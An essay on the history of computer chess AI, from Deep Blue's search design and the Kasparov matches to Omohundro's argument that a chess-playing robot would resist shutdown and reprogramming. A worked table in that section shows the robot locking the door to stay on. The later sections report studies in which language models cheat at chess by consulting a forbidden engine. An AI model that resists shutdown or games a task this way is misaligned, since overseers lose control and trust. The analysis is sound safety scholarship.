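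### How search displaced the imitation of human players

Shannon estimated that a 40-move chess game could unfold in 10¹²⁰ ways, too many for any machine to check. A machine that checked a million every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

A program therefore has to limit its search, and Shannon described two ways to do it. A Type A program follows every line of play to a fixed depth. A Type B program follows only the promising lines, but to a greater depth. Shannon preferred Type B because it is closer to how people play, and he expected Type A programs to be slow and weak.

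Research on human players supported his preference. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they studied positions. He found that grandmasters picked better possibilities to examine than players just below their level, but did not examine more of them.

Type B requires somebody to work out how a grandmaster knows which moves to ignore, while Type A needs only the minimax rule, an evaluation function and a fast computer. In the 1950s several researchers also found a shortcut for Type A, called alpha-beta pruning, which saves a great deal of work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that one move is worth +1 and starts to examine another. If the opponent's first reply to the second move leads to −5, the program can drop that move at once, because the opponent can always choose that reply and so the move can't be worth more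 than −5. If there are 30 replies, the program may be able to skip 29 of them.

A program that used this method, Chess 4.0, won the first computer championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, and programmers then almost completely abandoned Type B. Ensmenger explains this partly in social terms. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, so hobbyists could tinker with it. One version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Chess also already had ratings, tournaments and a huge library of recorded games, so researchers could show steady, measurable progress. Such progress was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding and language researchers had nothing comparable to show.

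Ensmenger also writes that performance rose in direct proportion to computing power. That can't be literally true, because each extra step of search depth multiplies the number of positions the program must examine. But the same program did play better on every new generation of computers, even without new ideas.

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. Ensmenger argues that chess failed in this role because programmers learned mainly how to win at chess, and their success drew researchers away from methods with wider uses. He makes a convincing case about computer chess, where minimax did displace other methods. His claim about AI as a whole is harder to accept, because other researchers in the same decades built expert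 systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists and owe little to minimax.

### Deep Blue's design

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, the engineers who built Deep Blue, described it in *Deep Blue* (2001) as a supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips that could do nothing but chess. One processor searched the top of the game tree and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few levels further and passed the positions they reached to the chips. The chips usually searched another four or five half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), followed up any captures or checks, and scored the results.

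People usually give Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second, which was typical for quiet positions. In the long searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. Much of this effort was wasted because it is hard to divide a search among hundreds of chips without giving some of them useless work. The team estimated from indirect evidence that the whole machine was 8 to 12% efficient, which would mean its 480 chips searched only about 40 to 60 times as fast as one chip would have alone.

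In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves. The team knew that this was not enough. Deep Thought had once lost to a player named Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked much further ahead than the machine. They therefore designed the search to go deeper where the moves were forced:

- A move earned credit if it was much better than every alternative, since the player then had little real choice.
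- The program kept a separate total for each side, and extended the line when one side's total reached 2. A total of 2.5 bought one extra half-move, and 3.25 bought two.
- The other side then lost the same amount of credit, which stopped the search from growing without end.

The team tested a smaller version of the machine on two positions from the match, and it searched some lines to an estimated depth of 39 or 40 half-moves. Deep Blue was therefore a Type A program with a good deal of Type B's selective search added, so the common description of it as purely exhaustive is too simple.

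Deep Blue's evaluation function was far more elaborate than earlier ones. Shannon's example formula counted pieces, weak pawns and legal moves. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the value of many of them depended on the rest of the position. For example, an exposed king mattered less as pieces left the board. The team set most of the values by hand. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with its weaknesses, and Joe Hoane translated Benjamin's notes into code.

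Deep Blue also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which Benjamin prepared with help from three other grandmasters. Beyond those positions, it gave some extra weight to moves that strong players had favoured, based on statistics from 700,000 recorded games.

| | 1996 version | 1997 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
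| Features in the evaluation function | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Result against Kasparov | lost 2–4 | won 3½–2½ |

Deep Blue roughly doubled in speed between its 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov, but the team spent most of that time on the evaluation function because they thought the search was already good enough.

### The two matches

In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Garry Kasparov, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game at tournament speed. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two. He had learned to play in ways that computers handled badly. At one point he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, and the machine could no longer match the position to its records or find a good plan.

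The rematch took place in New York in May 1997, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. Kasparov won the first game easily and lost the second. The next three were draws. In the sixth he chose an opening he had not played since 1982, got two moves in the wrong order, and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move.

This was enough to win the match, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because six games are a small sample. Kasparov also lost one of them through a slip of memory and resigned another that he could have drawn. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote that he had expected Kasparov to win easily and thought him poorly prepared, but that a machine would have beaten the champion sooner or later. Kasparov asked for a third match, but IBM refused and took the machine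 apart, so nobody could measure its strength properly. The question is no longer important, because no human can beat later programs.

### Whether brute force explains game two

The second game of the 1997 match is the hardest to explain by brute force. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position, where locked pawns leave few captures or threats to calculate. Computers usually played such positions aimlessly, while strong humans manoeuvred slowly and won. He then offered a pawn that he expected the machine to take. Deep Blue declined it and continued its attack, and Kasparov eventually resigned. According to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*, the game shocked even the machine's developers. Kasparov attributed one move to "the hand of God" and hinted that a person had intervened, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

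The *New York Times* article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) offers a more ordinary explanation from Benjamin, who had noticed that whenever Deep Blue could exchange pawns to open a file (a column of the board) for its rook, it did so too early. The old evaluation function awarded points for the rook only once the file was open, whereas a good player often keeps the exchange in reserve. The team changed the function to give a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn. The program could then wait without losing the points. Campbell and colleagues wrote that this feature was "of critical importance" in game two.

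Shannon's 1950 list of principles for a chess program included the rule that rooks belong on open files. So the play that seemed most human came partly from a textbook rule that a grandmaster had refined and an engineer had turned into a number.

Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, also thought that Deep Blue's strength came from its programming and not its speed. His evidence came from Fritz, a program with about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power. Fritz found 80% of Deep Blue's moves in the match within a minute or so. It found most of the others after six to eight hours, but it never found a handful, perhaps 1%.

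These figures support Friedel less than he thought. Good players agree on most moves anyway, and the remaining moves decide the game. With a thousandth of Deep Blue's power, Fritz could do in six to eight hours about 12 to 16% of the computation Deep Blue could do in three minutes. That brought it closer to Deep Blue's level, and it found most of the difficult moves, so search explains much of the difference between the two programs. Chess knowledge probably explains some of the last 1% of moves, though Fritz might have found those too if it had searched even longer.

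The designers' own judgement lies between these two views. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, called speed secondary but important, and in a later paper the team credited no single factor. Deep Blue also played game two less perfectly than it seemed, allowing a先 draw in a game it had been winning. By the next day, people following the match on the internet had shown that Kasparov could have forced a draw from the position in which he resigned.

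"Brute force" is therefore an incomplete description of how Deep Blue won, but a fuller one makes the machine look even narrower. A fast search might have some use on other problems, but giving extra credit for a rook behind the right kind of pawn is useful only in chess.

### Whether Deep Blue could think

Most of the experts journalists consulted talked about whether Deep Blue was thinking, and only a few about whether it was dangerous. In February 1996 the *New York Times* collected their views in an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

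In the same article, the philosopher John Searle said that chess is mathematically trivial, since both players can see everything and every position has a best move. By that standard, Go would be trivial too. He considered a machine that plays chess better than people do no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than they do. The comparison is unfair because Deep Blue could not be sure of finding the best move either, and it evaluated positions in the middle of the game with a formula that was often wrong.

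Searle's main objection was that intelligence requires consciousness. He said that Deep Blue did not worry about its next move or about whether its wife was bored by the length of the games. This may be a good reason to deny that Deep Blue had a mind, but it does not help predict what machines will be able to do, because no performance could meet the objection.

In *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay *Time* magazine published before the 1997 match was over, the computer scientist David Gelernter wrote that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. Once calculators could do arithmetic, people concluded that arithmetic doesn't need a mind, and he thought they should now conclude the same about chess. Yet he also thought it conceivable that one day "computers will be better than humans at nearly everything", though they would still have no minds. He treated whether a machine has a mind as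 a separate question from how capable it could become, so his essay gave little reason to feel reassured about the future of AI.

Herbert Simon took the opposite view. He admitted that he had not expected brute force to bring computers level with people, but pointed out that Deep Blue also discarded useless moves and judged positions in a sophisticated way. People do the same things in different proportions, so he was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. This was generous given the condition that he and Newell had set in 1958, since Deep Blue's designers had not been trying to simulate human thought.

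Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, thought that Deep Blue had some intelligence within a very narrow area. He began *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) by admitting that he had been wrong a year earlier, when he told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. When people told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew, since people are unaware of nearly everything that happens in their own minds. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on introspection, though McDermott himself tended to agree that grandmasters search differently. A shorter version of the essay appeared in the *New York Times*, and Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think Is Like Saying An Airplane* reproduces part of it.

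McDermott also compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, which really flies even though it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to argue that chess does not need thought. They agreed about what the machine did but not about whether to call it thinking, a choice that has no bearing on how useful or dangerous the machine was.

They also agreed that Deep Blue was narrow, and the evidence strongly supports this. Davis noted that Deep Blue could not explain what checkmate was or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce a very good next move. Chess skill turned out to be separable from general ability, and those who judged the machine harmless were right.

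### Tests from before and after the win

If the critics had changed their standards only to avoid giving a machine credit, their verdict would deserve less trust. Hofstadter did change his. In 1979 he treated chess as a creative activity comparable to music and literature, but by 1996 he thought it was intellectual and had none of their emotional depth, which he connected with mortality, resignation and joy. Chess had no more emotional depth in 1979 than in 1996, so this part of his revision looks like the AI effect.

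But he also had a better reason. His prediction had linked unbeatable chess to general intelligence, and machines were close to having the first without the second. He said openly that he had been wrong, more than a year before Kasparov lost the rematch. He no longer treated chess as a warning sign, but he was still worried about what computers might do. If one created music or literature at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing."

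Davis accepted that events had disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but thought him "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because people can step back from a game and think about how their opponent plays. Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses this way in 1996. Davis added that his point would stand even if a later machine overcame this advantage at chess. That qualification proved necessary in 1997, when Kasparov again chose openings to confuse the machine and lost the match. He later said that choosing these openings was a mistake because it made him play against his own instincts. Even so, the ability to step back is still a real difference between a person and Deep Blue.

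Some of the tests were new. According to MIT News' *Here & There*, the *Boston Globe* quoted Marvin Minsky two days after the match ended as saying that nobody knew how to make a machine understand even a simple children's story, or answer a question such as "Why did Jane do that?" Minsky described Deep Blue as a limited step in a slow progression. His test was fair because anybody could check it later, and today's language models answer such questions easily.

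In a 1998 article called "Chess Is Too Easy", the logician Selmer Bringsjord proposed storytelling as a harder test than chess. He had already spent seven years building a program to write very short stories, so he had not invented the standard in response to Deep Blue. The program could write about betrayal, which he had defined mathematically, but not about revenge or unrequited love. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* recounts his conclusion that computers would never beat human storytellers, though the limits of one program are weak evidence for that claim.

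Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, noticed the pattern while it was happening. In 1996 he told the *New York Times* that people who feared machines "don't need to lose any sleep just yet", then asked what the new arbitrary measure would be. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax return without being audited.

Anyone could have confirmed in 1997 that Deep Blue was narrow by giving it a task other than chess, so that judgement did not need any of these new tests. The tests matter more for the claim that AI as a whole was no cause for concern, because people could use them to find out when that claim had stopped being true. Most of the critics did not say what they would conclude if a machine passed.

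### IBM's "no" and Korf's reply

IBM's online list of frequently asked questions for the match included whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. The answer began, "The short answer is 'no.'" The company's text, quoted in Humanist's *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, described the machine as "less 'intelligent' than the stupidest person". This resembles the "quick moron" of the campaign nearly forty years earlier that Pamela McCorduck described.

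Richard Korf, an AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered IBM in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a paper in AAAI's workshop proceedings *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997). He conceded that by "AI" IBM seemed to mean the simulation of human thought, which Deep Blue did not attempt, but argued that AI had always included methods no human mind could use. AI researchers had taken up chess before the field had a name, and in the 1950s they had added evaluation functions and alpha-beta pruning to minimax search. Korf argued that this kind of search deserves to be called AI if any technique does.

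Korf was right about the history. He also pointed out an inconsistency in IBM's position, because it gave some of the credit to expert systems and cited the opening book as an example, though the book was a table of moves rather than a set of rules. He suspected that IBM preferred the term "expert systems" because "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation, partly from broken promises, including one of a chess champion within ten years. His explanation is plausible, but he cites no one from IBM to support it.

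His larger complaint was that researchers in successful areas such as expert systems and computer vision had drifted away and stopped calling their work AI, which left the field with its failures and its newest, unproven ideas. Steven DeRose (1997) made the same complaint on a mailing list two days after the match. In *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, he wrote that every time AI succeeds in some special area, that area becomes "no longer AI".

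If people stop counting each success as AI, the field will always seem to have achieved nothing, and a forecast that it will continue to achieve nothing will seem well supported. IBM's answer was accurate if AI means imitating people, but the public could learn nothing from it about what computers would be able to do next.

When somebody asked Hoane how much of the work on Deep Blue had gone into emulating human thought, he took IBM's side and said that none had. He said Deep Blue was not an AI project in any way, because "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". This was an odd thing for him to say, since he had spent months turning a grandmaster's observations into code.

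### "Racing Drosophila"

John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, complained instead that the field had learned little from this work. His review *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published in *Science* a month after the match, described the win as the end of a 22-year engineering effort and as a major sporting event. He wrote that chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 on "breeding racing Drosophila", which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

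McCarthy (1989) had made this point before the win. He wrote in a draft that chess programming had "rarely pursued scientific objectives" and had become more like a sport and a business. He also noted that Deep Thought had done millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it had just beaten. He took this as a sign that the program was missing something, and he wanted to know what.

His criticism bears on whether we can infer much about general AI from success at chess. Most of the machines on Shannon's 1950 list could not have been developed from chess programs, because minimax needs an opponent and an agreed way to score outcomes. Translation has no opponent, and there is no agreed way to score a melody. The designers of Deep Blue never claimed that it was a step towards general intelligence. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) compared the team's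 paper with a few press articles and found that the journalists speculated about the future of AI while the engineers avoided doing so, though the sample was too small to represent the press as a whole.

But McCarthy's comparison leaves out what chess did contribute, including alpha-beta pruning, which he had helped to invent. One of his own examples, in a passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, was Barbara Liskov's finding that for certain endgames, chess books give a way to tell whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than a program for winning. McCarthy thought that AI would need such comparisons. He objected to the tournaments because they rewarded faster machines rather than better understanding, and Ensmenger's history supports him on that. Nobody can know whether the same people would have discovered more if they had worked on something else.

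### Fear

The columnist Charles Krauthammer was one of the few prominent writers to argue that people should be frightened. In Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk*, he had already called Kasparov's loss of a single game in 1996 "species-defining". After the 1997 match he wrote an essay for the *Weekly Standard*, now online as the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). Its argument is based on game two. Some grandmasters had said they would have taken the machine for a great human player if they hadn't known who was playing. Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its answers from a person's. He accepted that this was true only of chess, which he called "a very big caveat".

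The limit to chess is too big a caveat for the argument, since Alan Turing's test is demanding because the questioner may ask about anything. The comparison also wasn't blind, as everybody knew which side was the computer.

Krauthammer's second argument was that the machine's intuition had appeared by accident. He quoted Hoane on its speed of calculation and concluded that "quantity becomes quality", comparing this to evolution producing minds by adding neurons. But the quality was not accidental. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, told the *New York Times* that in 1997 "the quality got in before the quantity started to apply". Hoane had not fully described his own work, and a fuller description would have weakened Krauthammer's argument.

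Krauthammer was most frightened that Deep Blue's designers could not explain particular moves. Murray Campbell had said of one of them that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Deep Blue also did not always play the same move in the same position, because its processors worked in parallel and small differences in timing changed which of them did what. Krauthammer took this variation for the beginnings of something like free will. His concern about explanation was more serious, and it persisted as machines became more complex. But people can understand a machine in general without being able to trace each decision. Krauthammer's example was a rook move in game two. Campbell and colleagues later identified a rule about rooks as critical to that game, although they did not connect it to that move.

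Krauthammer thought the danger was far off. He expected general intelligence to take perhaps decades more, and self-awareness and an independent will a few centuries after that, but he gave no method for either estimate. In 2016 the White House's science council also put general AI decades away, and argued that it should therefore hardly affect policy. Krauthammer took the same forecast as a reason for fear, so he and the council disagreed about how much a danger matters when it is decades off.

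Krauthammer may also have put the danger too far away, because he tied it to machines with wills of their own. Norbert Wiener's war machine could be dangerous without a will, if it controlled weapons and followed the wrong goal.

Kasparov's reactions to Deep Blue depended on how much he understood about its play. In the first game in 1996, it gave up a pawn for what looked like a long-term advantage. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov wrote that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He was reassured when he found out afterwards that the machine had calculated that it would win the pawn back within six moves. He still wondered whether a move that would be intelligent from a person is less so when a computer makes it for different reasons.

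In 1997 IBM refused to show Garry Kasparov Deep Blue's records until after the match, arguing that a human opponent would not reveal his thinking either. "I'm not afraid to admit that I'm afraid," Kasparov said during the match, and he later explained that things well beyond his understanding scared him. His fear had more to do with playing a secretive opponent for high stakes than with AI. In a 2017 book quoted in *Philosophical Implications AI Chess*, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better.

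## Omohundro's chess robot: the argument that a harmless goal can be dangerous

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine could be dangerous even if its only goal was to win at chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that, unless its makers designed it very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources even if this hurt people. Most people who argued about Deep Blue had taken it for granted that a machine with that goal could do little harm.

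The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and Omohundro summarised it at the conference in a ten-minute talk. Ron Arkin had just ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro replied that even chess robots could be harmful, and that the one he described would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

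### From winning games to resisting the off switch

Omohundro used "intelligent system" to mean one that has a goal and takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve it. The term covers systems built from neural networks, logical rules or anything else. The chess robot's goal is to win as many games as it can. It has a model of itself and its surroundings, so it can predict what will happen if somebody unplugs it.

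Omohundro later put the central step into a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once it is turned off, then it should try to stay on. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

Some invented numbers show how the robot would reach this conclusion. Suppose it wins two games a day and would last another 1,000 days if left on, so 2,000 future wins are at stake. Its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If the robot does nothing, there is a 5% chance that the owner will relent. If it locks the door, it loses enough time to win 10 games, but its chance of staying on rises to 30%.

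| Action | Chance of staying on | Wins lost through the effort | Expected future wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 0 | 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 |
| Lock the door | 30% | 10 | 0.30 × 2,000 − 10 = 590 |

The robot chooses the action with more expected wins, so it locks the door. In general, resisting is worthwhile for the robot if

(increase in the chance of staying on) × (future wins at stake) > (wins lost through the effort)

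With these numbers, the robot would resist being switched off if resisting raised its chance of staying on by more than half a percentage point, because 10 / 2,000 = 0.005.

The calculation includes no fear of death and no dislike of the owner. Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, points out that the programmer never built in any self-protection. Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about a robot told only to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has turned it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

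The robot would also have reason to protect its goal. Suppose its owner wants to reprogram it to spend half its time on checkers. The robot would then win only about 1,000 more games of chess, and its present goal gives no value to winning at checkers. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) concludes that the robot would resist the change. It would value checkers too after being reprogrammed, but it has to decide beforehand, using its present goal.

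Omohundro derived the robot's other dangerous tendencies in the same way. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy more computing power. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so he expected nearly every such system to seek them. Improving its own software would help the robot in every later game, but a botched change that altered its goal would do equally lasting damage, so it would study itself carefully before changing anything.

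Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, such as a system that deliberately gives itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm it, and lets its rivals know so that they are afraid to attack. He also warned that the robot's behavior depends greatly on how designers write down its goal. If the goal is to maximize a stored count of games won, the robot might increase the count without playing. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. The robot would then have no reason to tamper with the counter, but it would still resist shutdown because it has to stay on to win real games.

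### Narrow goals and narrow abilities

The narrowness argument assumes that the machine does only one thing. This could mean that it can't do anything else, or that it can do many things but does them all for one purpose. Deep Blue was narrow in both senses, since it could only produce chess moves. Omohundro's robot is narrow only in the second sense, because it has a single goal but knows about owners, plugs and other computers, and can act on them.

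Omohundro argues that a machine with a harmless goal is not necessarily harmless. His argument does not show that Deep Blue was dangerous. Deep Blue could only choose legal chess moves, and none of them affects the power supply, so it could not have raised its chance of staying on. The left-hand side of the formula above would have been zero. A faster Deep Blue would have been no different, because a deeper search of the game tree finds only more chess moves.

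The robot's problem also differs from the one Norbert Wiener described, in which a war machine pursued a goal that was not quite what its makers wanted. The chess robot's makers did want it to win at chess, but they failed to mention everything else they cared about, such as not breaking into other people's computers, because nobody expects a chess player to need such instructions.

Omohundro did not always distinguish a system's goals from its abilities. In the talk, he applied his argument to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those that other speakers had discussed. For a chess program, "sufficiently powerful" must mean having a model of the world and ways to act on the world. The argument gives no reason to think that ordinary chess programs will acquire either by getting better at chess. So Deep Blue was harmless because it lacked these abilities, not because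 winning at chess is a harmless goal.

### Whether a chess goal can reach outside the game

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, calls Omohundro's argument a major mistake. Its author doubts that programs have goals at all, since people choose both the algorithm and the set of possibilities it searches, but is willing to talk as if they did. The main objection is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space of chess. The essay says it is therefore "impossible by definition" for the program to start using tactics from outside the game, however much computing power it gets.

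This explains well why Deep Blue was safe. The author also considers the obvious reply that somebody might build a chess player with a larger search space, and answers that this reply assumes its conclusion. If people taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it would be unsurprising if the drone killed its opponent.

But this example supports most of Omohundro's argument, because the drone is dangerous even though its only goal is to win at chess. The essay is right that the danger comes from the drone's other abilities, but that is consistent with Omohundro's claim, which was only that a harmless goal doesn't remove the danger. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone would give such a trivial goal to such a capable machine. That seemed far-fetched when getting a machine to play chess meant building a chess program, but it is now routine for people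 to ask general-purpose language models to play chess and to give them access to a computer for the task.

### Whether real systems maximise anything

The robot in the example always picks the option with more expected wins. Real systems, including people, are rarely so consistent. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become more like the robot over time. He based this on a theorem from economics that, roughly, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score for how desirable it is.

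His example was a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Competitors would pressure a system to remove such flaws, and Omohundro thought that a system able to rewrite itself would also look for flaws that nobody had exploited yet.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the most careful reply to Omohundro's paper, which is one of its five case studies. The theorem shows that an inconsistent agent can be exploited, but not that it will turn itself into a maximiser. People buy pointless extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same trick, so they feel little pressure to become perfectly consistent. An agent might also decide that the change is too risky.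 A maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes, so an agent that doesn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the argument against human behaviour. If nearly every intelligent agent seeks self-improvement and resources, people should too, but many reject high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational. This is fair evidence against a universal drive for power. Human behaviour is less useful as evidence about shutdown. Most people, like the robot, try hard to stay alive, but they also value survival for its own sake, so their behaviour can't show whether a machine without that instinct would do the same.

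These objections seriously weaken the claim that advanced systems will become ruthless maximisers. They weaken the off-switch argument less, because it assumes only that a system plans ahead, has a goal it can't achieve once it is off, and notices this. A system could do all of that and still be inconsistent about Memphis and Chicago.

### Whether the conclusion is built in

Critics have also complained that Omohundro assumes the properties he claims to find in the machine. They are partly right. If the robot's only goal is to win future games, and it will do anything to win them, its resistance to shutdown follows by arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether anyone will build such a robot.

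The example is still useful to designers, because someone who read the robot's instructions would find only chess and could reasonably conclude that the robot was indifferent to its own survival. The argument also assumes that the robot's goal includes winning future games. If the goal were only to win the current game, and the owner waited until that game ended to switch the robot off, the robot would have no future wins to protect and no reason to lock the door. A designer could therefore avoid this particular problem by limiting the goal, provided that the machine really ends up with the limited goal.

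Omohundro was pessimistic about restricting what a system can do without changing its goal. If designers stop a system from editing its own code, for example, it may build another system to do the forbidden work. He expected an intelligent machine to treat every barrier as a problem to solve. This argument assumes that the machine is cleverer than the people who build the barriers, a much stronger assumption than the off-switch argument requires.

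Omohundro's word "drive" has probably made the conclusion sound more inevitable than it is. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought designers could prevent them. He recalls that he expected audiences to ask how to design safe systems, but some people stood up and shouted at him.

### A likely outcome or only a possible one

Armstrong and colleagues divided the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They judged the weak claim "nearly certainly true", because each step towards self-protection and power makes the system better at achieving its original goal. The strong claim depends on further assumptions, for example that a system's utility function would be much simpler than human morality, and that its drives would be strong enough for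 it to sacrifice everything else to them. They found these assumptions plausible but unproven.

They also suggested reading Omohundro's robot as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. Real shoppers don't follow the curves exactly, but economists learn something by asking how and why they differ. A designer could similarly explain why a particular system would not behave like the chess robot. This seems the best use of the argument, because the designer has to give a reason that people can check, such as that Deep Blue could only make chess moves.

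They also offered weaker evidence. Critics had often proposed easy ways to dispose of the danger, and each time the people warning of it had found flaws in them. But those people were defending their own thesis, so this mainly shows that quick rebuttals tend to be bad.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the idea more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He noted that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

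Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If the thesis is true, we could not rely on a machine to give up its goal as it became more intelligent. It could be far more intelligent than any person and still have no final goal beyond playing chess or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

He also corrected Omohundro's emphasis on the off switch. Software can copy itself, so a program may have little reason to keep one particular machine on, as long as something with the same goal still exists. Protecting the goal is therefore, in some ways, more fundamental than survival. If the chess robot's goal was that somebody should win games for its owner, it would have reason to help the owner replace it with a better robot.

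### Language models told to win at chess

For years, nobody could test this argument, because chess programs could not act outside the game and systems with broader abilities could not play it. General language models can do both, although many play badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random, and many did poorly even against that. When told to win, a model with broad abilities but little skill at chess may find it easier to look for help than to play well.

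Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, exploited loopholes in a simple chess test. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the same behaviour in eight other settings, such as sales and data entry. They compared four models before and after training that rewarded successful reasoning. All four exploited loopholes more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

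In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a favourable position in chess or Go, told them to win against another model, and left a clue leading to a game-playing program that an honest player would not consult. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use the program, GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of games, and Grok 4.7 tried in all of them.

These results count against the Utrecht essay's claim that a chess goal can't lead a system outside the game. The models' only task was to win a board game, and some looked for a way to win in the computer's files. But the experimenters had deliberately provided that opportunity, and using a forbidden chess program is very different from resisting shutdown. None of these chess experiments tested whether a model would protect itself or its goal.

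The behaviour also depended heavily on the wording of the task. In a separate chess test, the prompt said that Phan and colleagues wanted to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When they replaced that sentence with one about its chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra cheated in 15% of games instead of 90%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in none instead of 30%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be luck. The change in wording would have made no difference to Omohundro's robot. The models may have taken the first wording as permission to win by any means, since no language model could beat a top chess program by its own play.

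*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between a learned reflex, which a model repeats because training rewarded something similar, and flexible pursuit of a reward, in which the model finds new methods when the old ones stop working. The essay argues that the bad behaviour of current models looks more like reflex. Omohundro's argument is about flexible pursuit, so a better test would block the forbidden program and see whether the model looked for another way to win.

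Developers also seem able to reduce the behaviour. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026), Cawley reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were generally far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something designers can counteract, but it is hard to reconcile with his stronger suggestion that a capable system will get around whatever they try.

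## Watson on Jeopardy!, 2011: a narrow success that was oversold

In 2011 IBM's Watson won its *Jeopardy!* match by a wide margin. This time the company, rather than its critics, misjudged what the win meant. IBM presented it as the start of a new era and took the technology into cancer hospitals, where it achieved little.

### How Watson answered a clue

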